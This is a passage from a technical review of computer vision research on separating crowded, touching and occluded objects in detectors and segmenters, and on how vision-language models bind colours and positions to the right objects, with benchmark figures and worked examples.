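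Better placement cannot help when the true boxes overlap heavily. Chu and colleagues give the example of a knife and fork that occupy almost the same box. Candidates near them have almost the same features, so it is hard to train one to output the knife and another the fork. Their detector lets each candidate predict up to two objects. During training, it tries both ways of pairing the two predictions with the two true objects and uses the one with the lower loss. A modified rule, Set NMS, prevents two predictions from the same candidate from deleting each other. If one candidate outputs both people in the worked example, neither prediction deletes the other, despite their IoU of 0.54.

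Most of the improvement came from changing the deletion rule. Two predictions per candidate with ordinary NMS raised AP by only 1.6 points, while adding Set NMS brought the gain to 4.5. With a further refinement step, the detector found 74.6 percent of the overlapping people, up from 64.9, without doing worse on the others. Two predictions per candidate are still too few for three people in almost the same place, and predictions from different candidates can still delete each other.

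Hosang and colleagues had already built a network to replace NMS. It passes information between overlapping boxes and learns to lower the scores of duplicates, which meets both of their conditions. When Chu and colleagues tried it and a related network on CrowdHuman, both networks detected about 73 percent of the overlapping people but produced so many false boxes that AP fell by four to five points. Chu and colleagues had not fully tuned either network, so the comparison may be too harsh.

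### Predicting the whole set at once

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, built the same two conditions into the detector itself. Their model, DETR, has a fixed set of 100 queries, learned embeddings that each collect information from the image. Each query outputs either one box with a category or "no object". The queries also exchange information through attention, so each query's output can depend on what the others have detected.

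The training loss rests on one-to-one matching. Let y₁, …, y_N be the true objects, with enough "no object" entries to make N equal to the number of queries, and let ŷ₁, …, ŷ_N be the predictions. The matching is the assignment σ that gives every true object its own prediction at the lowest total cost:

σ̂ = argmin_σ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷ_σ(i))

The cost L is low when the prediction gives the right category a high probability and places the box well.

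In a simplified version of the cost, L is 1 − IoU minus the probability of the right category. Suppose three queries output the three boxes from the worked example, the first two fit their people exactly, and the scores serve as probabilities. L is −0.95 for matching the first box to the first person and −0.80 for matching the second box to the second person, for a total of −1.75. Using the duplicate for the first person instead would give 0.44 − 0.70 = −0.26 and raise the total to −1.06. The first assignment has the lower total, so the duplicate's target becomes "no object", and training lowers its score even though it lies on a real person. Under the usual rule that accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5, the same box would have counted as a correct example.

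DETR processes its queries in six successive layers, and Carion and colleagues tested the effect of applying NMS after each one. After the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged any information about the image, NMS improved AP by removing duplicates. The benefit shrank with every further layer, and after the last one NMS slightly reduced AP because it deleted correct boxes. This is good evidence that the exchange between queries removes duplicates, at least on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with about seven objects each.

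DETR's 100 queries limit it to reporting 100 objects, but it can miss objects well before reaching that limit. Carion and colleagues tested it on images with copies of the same object in some or all cells of a 10-by-10 grid. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were present, but only about 30 when all 100 were. They suspect that such images were too unlike the training data. In another artificial image, the model found all 24 giraffes, although no training image had more than 13.

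### Errors that remain without NMS

DETR matched Faster R-CNN on COCO but did much worse in crowds. In *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) raised the number of queries to 400 and measured an AP of 66.1 percent on CrowdHuman, against 85.0 for Faster R-CNN. Deformable DETR, a version in which each query reads only a small set of learned positions in the image, reached 86.7 percent, but its miss rate was still higher than Faster R-CNN's, at 54.0 percent against 50.4.

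Lin and colleagues traced part of the problem to where queries start. They are spread roughly evenly over the image, but people stand in clusters, so the model must divide each cluster among the queries with few cues about which query should detect which person. Some people ended up with more than three queries and others with none. *Ranking-based Adaptive Query Generation for DETRs in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) also identifies the fixed number of queries as a cause and adds a component that supplies extra ones.

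The queries also mixed up information from different people. On average, 34.9 percent of the positions that a query read lay outside its own person's box, and 69.7 percent of those lay inside a neighbour's box, so about a quarter of the positions were on someone else. Removing NMS doesn't fix this, because the mixing happens while the detector is still collecting features. This is a binding error in the strict sense, and making each query read from the right region helps more than improving the rule for deleting boxes.

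In *Progressive End-to-End Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that duplicates also persisted in end-to-end detectors. High-scoring predictions were mostly correct, but the rest were a mixture of duplicates and boxes for people who had otherwise been missed. The paper's method accepts the high-scoring predictions first, then uses nearby accepted boxes to reconsider each of the others. This lowers the scores of duplicates while still allowing people without a box to get one.

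Later work has improved results on CrowdHuman further, as Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner (2025) show in *CrowdQuery*. Their own method predicts a map of how crowded each part of the image is and passes it to the queries.

| Method | Year | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictions per candidate | 2020 | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| Deformable DETR, accepting strong predictions first | 2022 | 92.1 | 41.5 |
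| DDQ | 2023 | 93.8 | 39.7 |
| DDQ with CrowdQuery | 2025 | 94.0 | 39.0 |

Dähling and colleagues note that results on CrowdHuman have been converging. The two best methods reintroduce NMS. DDQ starts with a much larger pool of queries and runs NMS on them after each layer, so that fewer near-identical queries compete for the same person. It also does this during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

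Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, checked for remaining duplicates in newer DETR-type detectors by measuring how much NMS still improved AP. With one layer, NMS added 2.4 to 3.0 points on COCO. With the usual six, it added at most 0.2 on COCO and CrowdHuman, and at a threshold of 0.7 it reduced AP on CrowdHuman by up to 0.3. A small gain does not prove that few duplicates remain, because NMS may delete about as many correct detections of neighbours as duplicates.

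Their own method sorts the queries much as NMS does, with the most confident first and its closest rivals directly after it. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, then adjusts the queries in that order without deleting any. On CrowdHuman, this raised a stricter form of AP, which also rewards exact box placement, from 46.5 to 47.6 percent for one detector and from 48.4 to 49.2 percent for another. The order seems to matter, since on COCO the same network gained almost nothing with the queries in their original order and did slightly worse with a random one.

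Small detectors for limited hardware remain far less reliable. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports that its model reaches 52.9 percent recall and 79.7 percent precision on CityPersons. At those rates, the model outputs about 66 boxes for every 100 pedestrians, and about 53 of those boxes are correct.

Even the best detector in the table has a miss rate of 39 percent, despite an AP of 94 percent. This is possible because the miss rate is measured with at most one false box per image, in images with about 23 people. The detector puts a box on nearly everyone, but many of these boxes score no higher than false ones. Detectors with queries seem especially prone to this. On STCrowd, a newer collection of crowd scenes, Dähling and colleagues found that Deformable DETR had the same AP as Chu and colleagues' detector, 89.6 percent, but a miss rate of 39.5 percent compared with 30.7. DDQ with CrowdQuery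 nearly matched Chu and colleagues' detector, with a miss rate of 31.4 percent.

To get a count from a detector, researchers have to pick a cut-off and accept both missed objects and false boxes. Zheng and colleagues' version of Deformable DETR reached a Jaccard index of 84.0 percent on CrowdHuman. If a detector at that level outputs 100 boxes for 100 people, about 91 of the boxes are correct, nine people have no box, and nine boxes are false. The count is still exactly right because the errors cancel out, which matters when researchers use detectors to check the number of objects in generated images.

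## How segmenters separate touching and partly hidden objects

A detector's box can include parts of neighbouring objects. A segmenter assigns individual pixels to objects, so it can in principle follow the border between two people whose boxes almost coincide. It has to group the pixels that belong to the same object, which is hardest when objects touch or partly hide each other.

### Why category labels merge neighbours

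The simplest kind of segmenter gives each pixel a category. To turn the result into objects, a program can treat every connected group of pixels with the same label as one object. A row of eight pixels across two touching cells, with 1 for cell and 0 for background, might look like this:

0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0

Every label is correct, but the row contains a single group of six pixels. To record two cells, it would have to read 0 1 1 1 2 2 2 0. Better category labels can't separate the cells, because both belong to the same category.

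One early remedy was to train the network to label a thin strip of background between touching cells. Ordinary training penalizes missing this strip only slightly. If two cells cover 1,000 pixels each and the strip covers 30, a network that labels the strip as cell gets only 1.5 percent of the pixels wrong, but the two cells are counted as one. The original U-Net, a 2015 network for biomedical images, therefore used a loss that gives extra weight to separating touching cells, as *Boundary-Aware Instance Segmentation in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) recounts. This works less well when the borders are blurred or the cells overlap, since there may be no visible strip to label.

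Treating each connected group as one object can also split an object. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (2026) gives the example of a hand holding a pen. The hand covers the middle of the pen, leaving two separate pieces visible, and this procedure would count them as two pens.

### Three ways to recover instances

One solution is for a detector to draw a box around each object and for a second step to decide which pixels in the box belong to that object. CellSAM, a model for microscope images, works this way. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (Archit and Pape, 2026) points out that if the detector misses a cell, the second step can't recover it. A box around two cells can also produce one mask that covers both.

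Other methods start from the pixels. Cellpose-SAM, another microscopy model, predicts three values for each pixel: the probability that it lies in a cell, and the vertical and horizontal parts of an arrow leading towards the cell's centre. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026) describes the next step, in which a program follows the arrows from each pixel and groups the pixels that arrive at the same centre. In the row above, the arrows would be:

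0 → • ← → • ← 0

Neighbouring pixels on either side of the border have arrows that point away from each other, so they end up in different cells. If the network misses the border and all the arrows lead to one point, the cells merge. If the arrows in a long, curved cell lead to two points, the cell splits.

A related model, µSAM, predicts how far each pixel is from its cell's centre and border. Cut-offs on these distances leave a small seed inside each cell, and the seeds then grow until they meet. Loose cut-offs can leave the seeds of two touching cells joined, while strict ones can break the seed of a long cell into pieces. No cut-offs work for every image, because two round cells that touch can have the same silhouette as one dumbbell-shaped cell. The network needs other cues to tell them apart, such as a faint line or a change in texture.

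Both pixel-based methods give each pixel to at most one cell, so they can't represent the hidden part of a cell that lies under another. Models with learned queries don't have this restriction. They extend DETR, the detector with a fixed set of queries, so that each query outputs a mask as well as a box and a score. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) has 200 queries by default. One query can still cover two neighbouring objects, or two queries can each cover part of the same object. *Holi-Spatial* (2026) shows SAM 3 detecting one partly hidden bed as two.

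### Measurements on cells

Archit and Pape compared models of all these types on 36 microscopy datasets. Their score uses the same ratio as the Jaccard index for crowd detection, but counts cells instead of people. A match requires an IoU above a threshold, and the final score averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

If a single mask covers two cells of equal size, its IoU with each is 0.5, which doesn't exceed any of the thresholds, so the score is 0. If one cell makes up 70 percent of the merged area, the mask matches that cell at the four lowest thresholds. The score is 1/2 at those thresholds and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2. The count is wrong by one cell in both cases. The score also falls when the count is right but the outlines are imprecise, so it doesn't measure merging alone.

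Cellpose-SAM ranked among the top three models for each of the four image types. CellSAM did worse than the other microscopy models but better than SAM 3 and the original SAM. This ranking doesn't show that following arrows is better than detecting boxes, because the models' training data also differ. Cellpose-SAM learned from 3.34 million labelled cells and nuclei, one of the largest sets in the comparison.

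A fairer test of the grouping step keeps the network fixed. Archit and Pape replaced the seed-growing step in µSAM and a related model for tissue images with a procedure that can place several points in the same cell. The model outputs a mask for each point, and NMS removes masks that nearly coincide, so a long cell with two seeds can still get one mask. NMS is also less likely to remove a real cell here than when it compares boxes, because the masks of two touching cells hardly overlap even when their boxes do. The change improved results on 26 of the 36 datasets without retraining, so some of the earlier errors came from the grouping step, not the network's predictions.

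SAM 3, which segments everything that matches a short phrase, often made errors for a different reason. Its score on one set of fluorescent nuclei depended heavily on the phrase: 0.37 for "cell", 0.05 for "dot", 0.39 for "dots" and 0.51 for "bright spots". With "nucleus", it found almost nothing. The images were the same each time, so much of the difference must come from matching the phrase to the objects.

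### Parts, wholes and promptable segmenters

The original Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes a click or a box and returns a mask. A click on a bicycle's tyre doesn't show whether the user wants the tyre or the whole bicycle, so SAM outputs three candidate masks and estimates the quality of each. *UnSAMv2* (2025) replaces the three candidates with a continuous setting that ranges from part to whole.

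To segment a whole image, SAM places a grid of points over it, produces masks for each point, and removes duplicates with NMS. This can leave separate masks for a bicycle and its tyre in the output. If the tyre covers a fifth of the bicycle's area, their IoU is 0.2, far too low for NMS to delete either. *AI-Driven Segmentation and Analysis of Microbial Cells* (2025) reports the same problem in microscope images, where a single cell can receive one large mask and one or two smaller ones inside it. The extra masks inflate the count unless a later step removes them.

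A better test for nested masks divides the shared area by the area of the smaller mask. This gives 1 for the tyre and the bicycle. Carion and colleagues use it to find overlapping masks in SAM 3. Phrases can be as ambiguous as clicks. For example, people disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame. If half the training labels follow each reading, a model minimises its loss by outputting both masks with 50 percent confidence. The team therefore added two alternative output heads and, for each training example, updated only the one with the lower loss, so that each could specialise in one reading. Another component chooses between them. These changes reduced the number of overlapping instances by 15 percent.

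Ambiguity can also be useful. In the pen example, a single click on either visible piece can make SAM return the whole pen. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* uses this agreement as evidence that the pieces belong to one object. Several clicks on the same piece tend to shrink the mask to that piece. Using four clicks at a time instead of one lowered the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 11.7 points.

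### Crowded and similar objects

SAM 3 counts well when objects are easy to see and name. Carion and colleagues report that it gave the exact number on 93.8 percent of images in CountBench and 86.2 percent in PixMo-Count, two collections of counting questions. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested it on clean grids of objects. In one set, whose object types were chosen because SAM 3 could recognise them, it was exactly right on 90 percent of images with 12 objects and 83 percent of those with 20 or 30. In a set without this selection, it was right on 76 to 79 percent and gave a count of zero on 20 percent. When SAM 3 fails on a clean grid, it has usually failed to recognise the kind of object, so very few errors could come from merging or splitting objects.

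Crowds are much harder. In *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) counted people in 167 video frames of the Hajj, where many pilgrims wear nearly identical white garments. They compared a SAM 3-based counter against YOLO-World, which counts boxes, and APGCC, which marks heads as points. The table gives each model's mean absolute error (MAE), which is how far its count was from the true count on average.

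| People per frame | SAM 3 masks | YOLO-World boxes | APGCC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 62.1 | 100.2 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 308.1 | 304.8 | 114.9 |
| About 1,700 | 1,698.1 | 1,699.1 | 391.7 |

The SAM 3 counter's output fell as the crowd grew, with a correlation of −0.89 between its count and the true one. AlYabis and colleagues attribute this to the masks of adjacent people fusing, which they observed in the most congested areas. Fusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a counter that merged people in pairs would still report half the crowd, and this one missed almost all of the 1,700 people. The limit of 200 queries can't explain that either, since it would still allow a count of 200. YOLO-World, which produces no masks, failed just as badly. In the densest scenes, both models seem to stop detecting most individuals, perhaps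 because each person is small and mostly hidden. With only nine videos, the effect of density is hard to separate from the effects of camera angle and distance.

APGCC did better in dense frames, probably because a head often stays visible from above when the body is hidden. But it isn't a reliable counter, since it counted about twice as many people as there were across the eight less extreme videos.

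Resolution also limits how well a system can separate objects. *RECOUNT* (2026) describes a counting system that divides every image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches. In a dense region, several objects can share one patch, and their features blend. The system therefore crops crowded regions and processes each crop separately with a new grid of the same size. This recovers objects that the original grid could not separate.

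Some reference labels also merge objects. Carion and colleagues let annotators draw one "group" mask around small objects that were hard to separate. On part of their own benchmark, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored 72.8 on a measure that combines recognising whether something is present with outlining each instance. People scored well below 100 partly because annotators interpret the same phrase differently.

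*Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) found that SAM 3 missed 1,393 apples in orchards, many of them heavily hidden, and output 2,074 false ones. Its total was therefore 681 too high.

### Visible and amodal masks

A visible (modal) mask covers only the pixels where an object can be seen, while an amodal mask also covers the parts hidden behind other objects. *ViTA-Seg* (2025) defines the occluded mask as the amodal mask minus the visible one. An amodal mask joins the two ends of the pen into one object, so it is useful for counting as well as estimating shape. The network may already contain the information needed to join them, since occlusion had no clear effect in Singal's probes on whether visible patches of the same object matched.

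Amodal labels are hard to make because nobody can see the hidden part. For *Semantic Amodal Segmentation* (2015), Zhu, Tian and colleagues had annotators outline each region in full, name it, and order overlapping regions by depth. Naming helps because people who agree that something is a horse have similar expectations about its hidden legs. Two annotators' regions counted as a match if their IoU was at least 0.5. The median F1 score for agreement between annotators was 0.723 for full regions and 0.756 for their visible parts.

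This measure is too lenient to show that people agree almost as well about hidden parts as about visible ones. In this dataset, 21 percent of a region was hidden on average. If two annotators agree on the visible 79 percent of an object but draw shapes that don't overlap for the rest, their IoU is 79/(79 + 21 + 21), or 0.65, which still counts as agreement. Zhu and colleagues found less agreement on individual regions when objects were heavily hidden or had many movable parts.

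Computer-generated scenes avoid guesswork about hidden parts. *ViTA-Seg* places 15 to 20 virtual objects in a bin and obtains exact visible and amodal masks automatically, although the scenes may differ from real ones. Another solution is to label only what the image supports. In *EgoMaize*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,276 maize plants whose leaves and stems cross. Visible masks often cut a plant into fragments, while full amodal masks would have required guesses about what lay behind its neighbours. The annotators therefore filled a gap only when nearby visible parts showed that the same plant continued across it. They marked maize as "ignore" when they could not tell which plant it belonged to, so it did not affect a model's score. Li and colleagues found that annotators were more consistent under this rule than when they completed every plant. The models they tested still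 did worse on plants that were less visible.

The usual score for amodal masks, the IoU of the whole predicted mask with the whole true one, can also hide failures. *Training for X-Ray Vision* (2025) gives a second version for the hidden part alone, where M is the true visible mask, A the true amodal mask and Â the predicted one:

IoU_occ = |(Â − M) ∩ (A − M)| / |(Â − M) ∪ (A − M)|

IoU_occ removes the visible pixels before comparing the masks. If an object covers 100 pixels, 20 of them hidden, a model that outlines only the visible part scores 0.80 on IoU and 0 on IoU_occ.

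*Real-VAS* (2026) compares models on real video. SAM 2, the 2024 version of SAM for video, predicts masks only for the visible parts of objects. It scored 0.621 overall but only 0.066 on hidden regions. Diffusion-VAS and TABE, which are designed to predict amodal masks that include the hidden parts, scored 0.655 and 0.542 overall. SAM 2 therefore ranks above TABE on the standard overall measure, although only TABE is designed to predict hidden parts.

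### Counting objects behind an occluder

Amodal masks concern objects that are at least partly visible, or were visible earlier in a video. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can count objects in a still image when some are completely hidden. Each image shows objects in a regular pattern, such as a grid or a circle, with a black box over part of it. The model must count all the objects, assuming the pattern continues behind the box.

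The test has 924 photographs, with an average of 61 objects of which 14 are hidden, and 1,250 simple drawings, with an average of 10 objects of which about three are hidden. For a true count y and an answer ŷ, the error is

100 · |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

averaged over all images. An answer of 16 for 20 objects gives an error of 4/36, or 11.1 percent. Failing to give a number counts as 100 percent.

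Three students new to the task had an average error of 3.8 percent on a sample of 100 photographs and 0.9 percent on 100 drawings. On the same images, GPT-4o, the best of four models from 2024, had errors of 14.1 percent on the photographs and 8.4 percent on the drawings. These results don't cover current models.

To separate the possible causes, Pothiraj and colleagues then ran three of the models on all the photographs without the box, with the box, and with text listing the coordinates of either the visible objects or all objects. The table gives the errors in percent.

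| Model | No box | Box | Box and visible coordinates | Box and all coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 |

Most of GPT-4o's error was present before the box hid any objects, so its main difficulty was counting what it could see. Giving it a text list of the visible objects' coordinates reduced the error by 5.6 points. Adding the hidden objects to the list reduced it by another 6.3, which suggests that inferring the rest of the pattern was also difficult. This split is approximate because exact coordinates also make the pattern easier to infer. Even with every object listed, InternVL2 had an error of 17.5 percent. That task doesn't require vision, so the remaining error comes from counting items in text.

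The models could often identify the pattern. On the drawings with a box, they chose correctly between rectangle, triangle and circle 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But recognising a grid is easier than working out how many rows and columns it has.

CountGD, a specialised counting model, uses a much simpler strategy and counts only visible objects. On the 149 photographs that were not in its training data, its error rose from 3.2 to 10.3 percent when the box was added, but it still beat all four vision-language models. Giving those models CountGD's count of the visible objects reduced their errors, but on the whole they still did worse than CountGD alone. A moderate error on this test is therefore no evidence that a model has inferred anything about the hidden objects.

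### When the image does not settle the count

CAPTURe uses regular patterns so that viewers can infer the number of hidden objects from the visible ones. Pothiraj and colleagues contrast these patterns with a partly covered random pile of coins, where the covered area may contain many coins or none and a viewer can't tell which. A wrong answer is evidence of faulty perception or reasoning only if the image provides enough information to find the right one. The students' low error shows that CAPTURe's images usually provide enough.

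Other tests are less clear. *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) places black rectangles over roughly 25 to 35 percent of the objects in ordinary counting photographs and keeps the original count as the correct answer. If the objects don't form a pattern, other counts may also fit the picture. The rectangles are also centred on real objects, so a model trained on such images could learn to add about one object per rectangle without understanding the scene.

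*Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection* (2026) reports a contest in which people guessed the number of objects in 45 real stacks, where most objects are hidden. Most participants counted along each side and multiplied, which worked badly. The images may still contain enough information, since estimating a stack's volume may work better than multiplying its sides. But because people did badly, human performance can't serve as the standard for these stacks, though it can for CAPTURe.

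The correct count depends on a rule about what to include, even for visible objects. The annotators of the Hajj videos left out people who were heavily hidden, whereas CAPTURe includes completely hidden objects. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five people independently outlined objects in 186 kitchen images. When all five marked an object, their masks agreed closely, with an average IoU of 0.90. But for 187 of the 1,422 objects listed, or 13 percent, some of them drew a mask and others did not.

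## How vision-language models assign attributes to objects

Detectors and segmenters have to mark out an object before they can report anything about it. A vision-language model (VLM) can name a colour without that step, so it may recognise every feature in a picture and still attach one to the wrong object. Early evidence of this came from CLIP and similar models. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis et al., 2022) and *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) found that such models matched images to captions largely by the concepts the two shared, and made little use of how those concepts were paired. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes Winoground, which tests for the same weakness with 400 sets of two images and two captions. The model has to match both captions in a set to the right images.

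### Errors rise when objects share features

Campbell and colleagues tested four VLMs from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are now out of date, but later studies still use the same tasks.

One task adapts the search experiments of Treisman and Gelade. In the easy version, four models had to report whether a picture of red circles also contained anything green. In the hard version, they had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each picture held between 4 and 50 non-target objects. All four models were always right in the easy version. In the hard version, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

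A plain list of features is enough to solve the easy version but not the hard one, because there the list contains red, green, L and T whether or not the image has a green L.

In a counting task with 1 to 20 shapes, accuracy was very high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar representations. But swapping features between identical objects would change nothing, so the result suggests that the models have trouble keeping instances apart rather than pairing features incorrectly.

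The scene-description task tests pairing more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. To predict where they would go wrong, the team counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes them up may report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

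T = Σᵢ cᵢ · sᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of other objects with the same colour as object i, and sᵢ the number with the same shape. Nine objects that cover every combination of three colours and three shapes have 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets. Nine objects that all differ in both colour and shape have none.

The models' descriptions contained more errors when scenes had more triplets or more objects. Image generators showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that shared features cause errors, but weaker evidence that triplets in particular do, because scenes with many triplets also have fewer distinct colours and shapes, which makes the objects more alike in general.

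The last task was a visual analogy. The model had to choose which of two pairs of shapes showed the same relations as a source pair, for example "same shape, different colour". The team presented the three pairs either in one image or in three separate ones. The table gives percent accuracy on the analogy and on listing all the features in the problem.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Features, one image | Features, separate images |
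|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91 | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4v fits the binding account best, because it read the features better from separate images and then solved almost every analogy. Gemini doesn't fit the account, because splitting the image barely helped it on the analogy, where guessing gives 50 percent. Most of Gemini's difficulty must have another cause, probably reasoning about relations.

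Campbell and colleagues propose that the models resemble hurried human vision in their pattern of errors. The models find single features easily but struggle with combinations, their limit for counting is near the human limit for subitizing, and they make more errors when objects share features. But the models were not short of time in any obvious sense. The prompts for search and counting included instructions to describe each object before answering, so the models could go through the objects one by one in text. This evidently didn't prevent the errors, perhaps because the models drew every description from the same crowded representation of the picture.

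### Finding an object through its position

In most VLMs, a vision transformer turns the image into patch tokens, and a language model processes these together with the prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words. Assouel and colleagues studied how the language model finds a described object's features. They gave VLMs a picture and an unfinished caption that left out one object. If the picture showed an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, the caption might be "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model had to continue with "purple triangle".

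They found three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads. In Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, the stages are:

1. **Retrieving a position.** Heads in layers 12 to 16 match the words "orange triangle" to the image and return an index for that object's position.
2. **Selecting a position.** Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the index of the object that the caption has not mentioned yet.
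3. **Retrieving features.** Heads in layers 20 to 27 use this index to collect the colour and shape from the patches at that position.

The index represents an object's position, not its colour or shape. In layer 19, activations at the last token of the caption clustered by the missing object's position, regardless of its features. In layer 27, they clustered by its features instead.

To show that the model uses the index, the team ran it on a second picture in which the two triangles had changed places. They then copied the output of individual heads at the last token from the second run into the first. In the second picture, the missing purple triangle is on the left. If a head carries features, copying its output should leave the answer at "purple". If it carries a position, the first run should now look left and answer "orange". The team scored each head by

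s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a])

where M is the model's output score for a word, c the original run, c\* the run with the copied output, a the original answer and a\* the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If "orange" scores 4 points below "purple" before the change and 3 above it afterwards, s = 3 − (−4) = 7. The heads with high scores in this test were concentrated in layers 18 and 19, as the account predicts.

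In a more direct test, the team edited the index itself. They estimated an average index for "left" and for "right", then subtracted one from the heads' output and added the other. On realistic computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals, this switched the model's answer to the other animal in more than 79 percent of cases at each of the three stages in all seven models. These are best-case figures, because the team tried several edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the most effective settings.

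In an earlier version of the work, from June 2025, Assouel and colleagues edited the keys of the image patches instead. When they swapped the position component of two objects' keys in layers 21 to 28 of Qwen2-VL, the model gave the other object's colour 93 to 99 percent of the time. The same edit in earlier layers had far less effect.

The index often reflects an object's position relative to the other objects. In the Qwen models, an object in the exact centre of the picture had a different index when it was the lower right member of a group than when it was the upper left one. This reliance on relative position was weaker in LLaVA, another family of open models.

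The index seems to originate mainly in the vision transformer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* removed position information from the transformer's output. It replaced each coloured square's embeddings with those of the same square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's embeddings with those of an empty picture. Accuracy on questions about left and right fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. The language model's middle layers had rebuilt some of the order, so they serve as a backup.

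Swapping the embeddings of the objects alone did not reliably change the answer, because this position information is also spread over the background. Edits to the objects' keys may have succeeded because the task was different. A model may need only the index on a shape's patches to name the shape's colour, but it may also use position information in the background to work out what lies to the left of something.

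Strengthening the position signal can correct mistakes. The team trained probes to read an object's position, then added the probes' learned directions to every patch token. On questions about whether one object in a photograph was left of, right of, above or below another, accuracy rose from 53 to 72 percent for a small Gemma 3 model and from 60 to 82 percent for a small Qwen2-VL. Adding random directions raised it to only 57 and 65 percent. The team chose the strength separately for each picture, which inflates all four results, so the gap between probe and random directions is a fairer measure.

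Assouel and colleagues link binding errors to the same index. They compared grids whose objects shared many features with grids of more varied objects. Their 3-by-3 grids with shared features contain every combination of three colours and three shapes, which gives the 36 triplets worked out above, while the varied 3-by-3 grids have none. The models represented positions less clearly when features were shared, both when matching the caption to the image and when selecting the missing object.

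They then tried to repair the index in Qwen2-VL. For each grid with shared features, they replaced the activation at the last token in layer 18 with the average activation from varied grids in which the missing object was in the same position.

| Grid | Varied objects | Shared features | Shared features, index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

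The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It isn't a practical remedy, because it gave the model the correct position of the missing object, but it helps locate the fault. At least half of the extra errors seem to arise because the model has not identified the right position by layer 18. The others may arise later, when it collects the features, or may remain because an average is a poor substitute for a precise index. Even with varied objects, the model failed on about a fifth of the larger grids, so shared features can't fully explain the failures.

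### Colours that belong to another object

These experiments mostly used coloured shapes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, tested whether models confuse real objects of the same kind. Their August 2026 benchmark has 524 images with rows of three to six cars, cups, people or other objects, and 9,580 questions in four forms:

- "What color is the leftmost car?"
- "Where is the red car?"
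- "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
- "Is the middle car red?"

A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the row. If a row has a white, a black and a red car, answering "black" for the white car is misbinding, but answering "green" is not. The misbinding rate is the share of all questions that get such an answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Share of misbindings from an adjacent object |
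|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 77.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 78.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that neighbouring objects of the same kind compete with each other. The last column supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the rows are short and a wrong answer will often name an adjacent object by chance. In a row of n objects, a randomly chosen wrong object is adjacent to the right one with probability 2/n, which is 67 percent for three objects and 33 percent for six. The average across the objects in this benchmark is about 60 percent, compared with the observed 77 to 85 percent. Part of that difference may come from the third form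 of question, which mentions the colour of an adjacent object, so a model that simply repeats "red" from the question is counted as naming that object.

An answer that matches another object's colour also does not prove that the model took the colour from that object. For the questions that ask for a colour, the team also cropped the image around the target and asked for its colour directly. The crop removed most of the other objects from view, yet between 9.0 and 15.6 percent of answers still matched the colour of another object in the row. Some of these matches may come from fragments of neighbours at the edge of the crop, but many are probably ordinary colour-naming mistakes that match by chance. Even in these crops, no model named more than 72 percent of the colours correctly.

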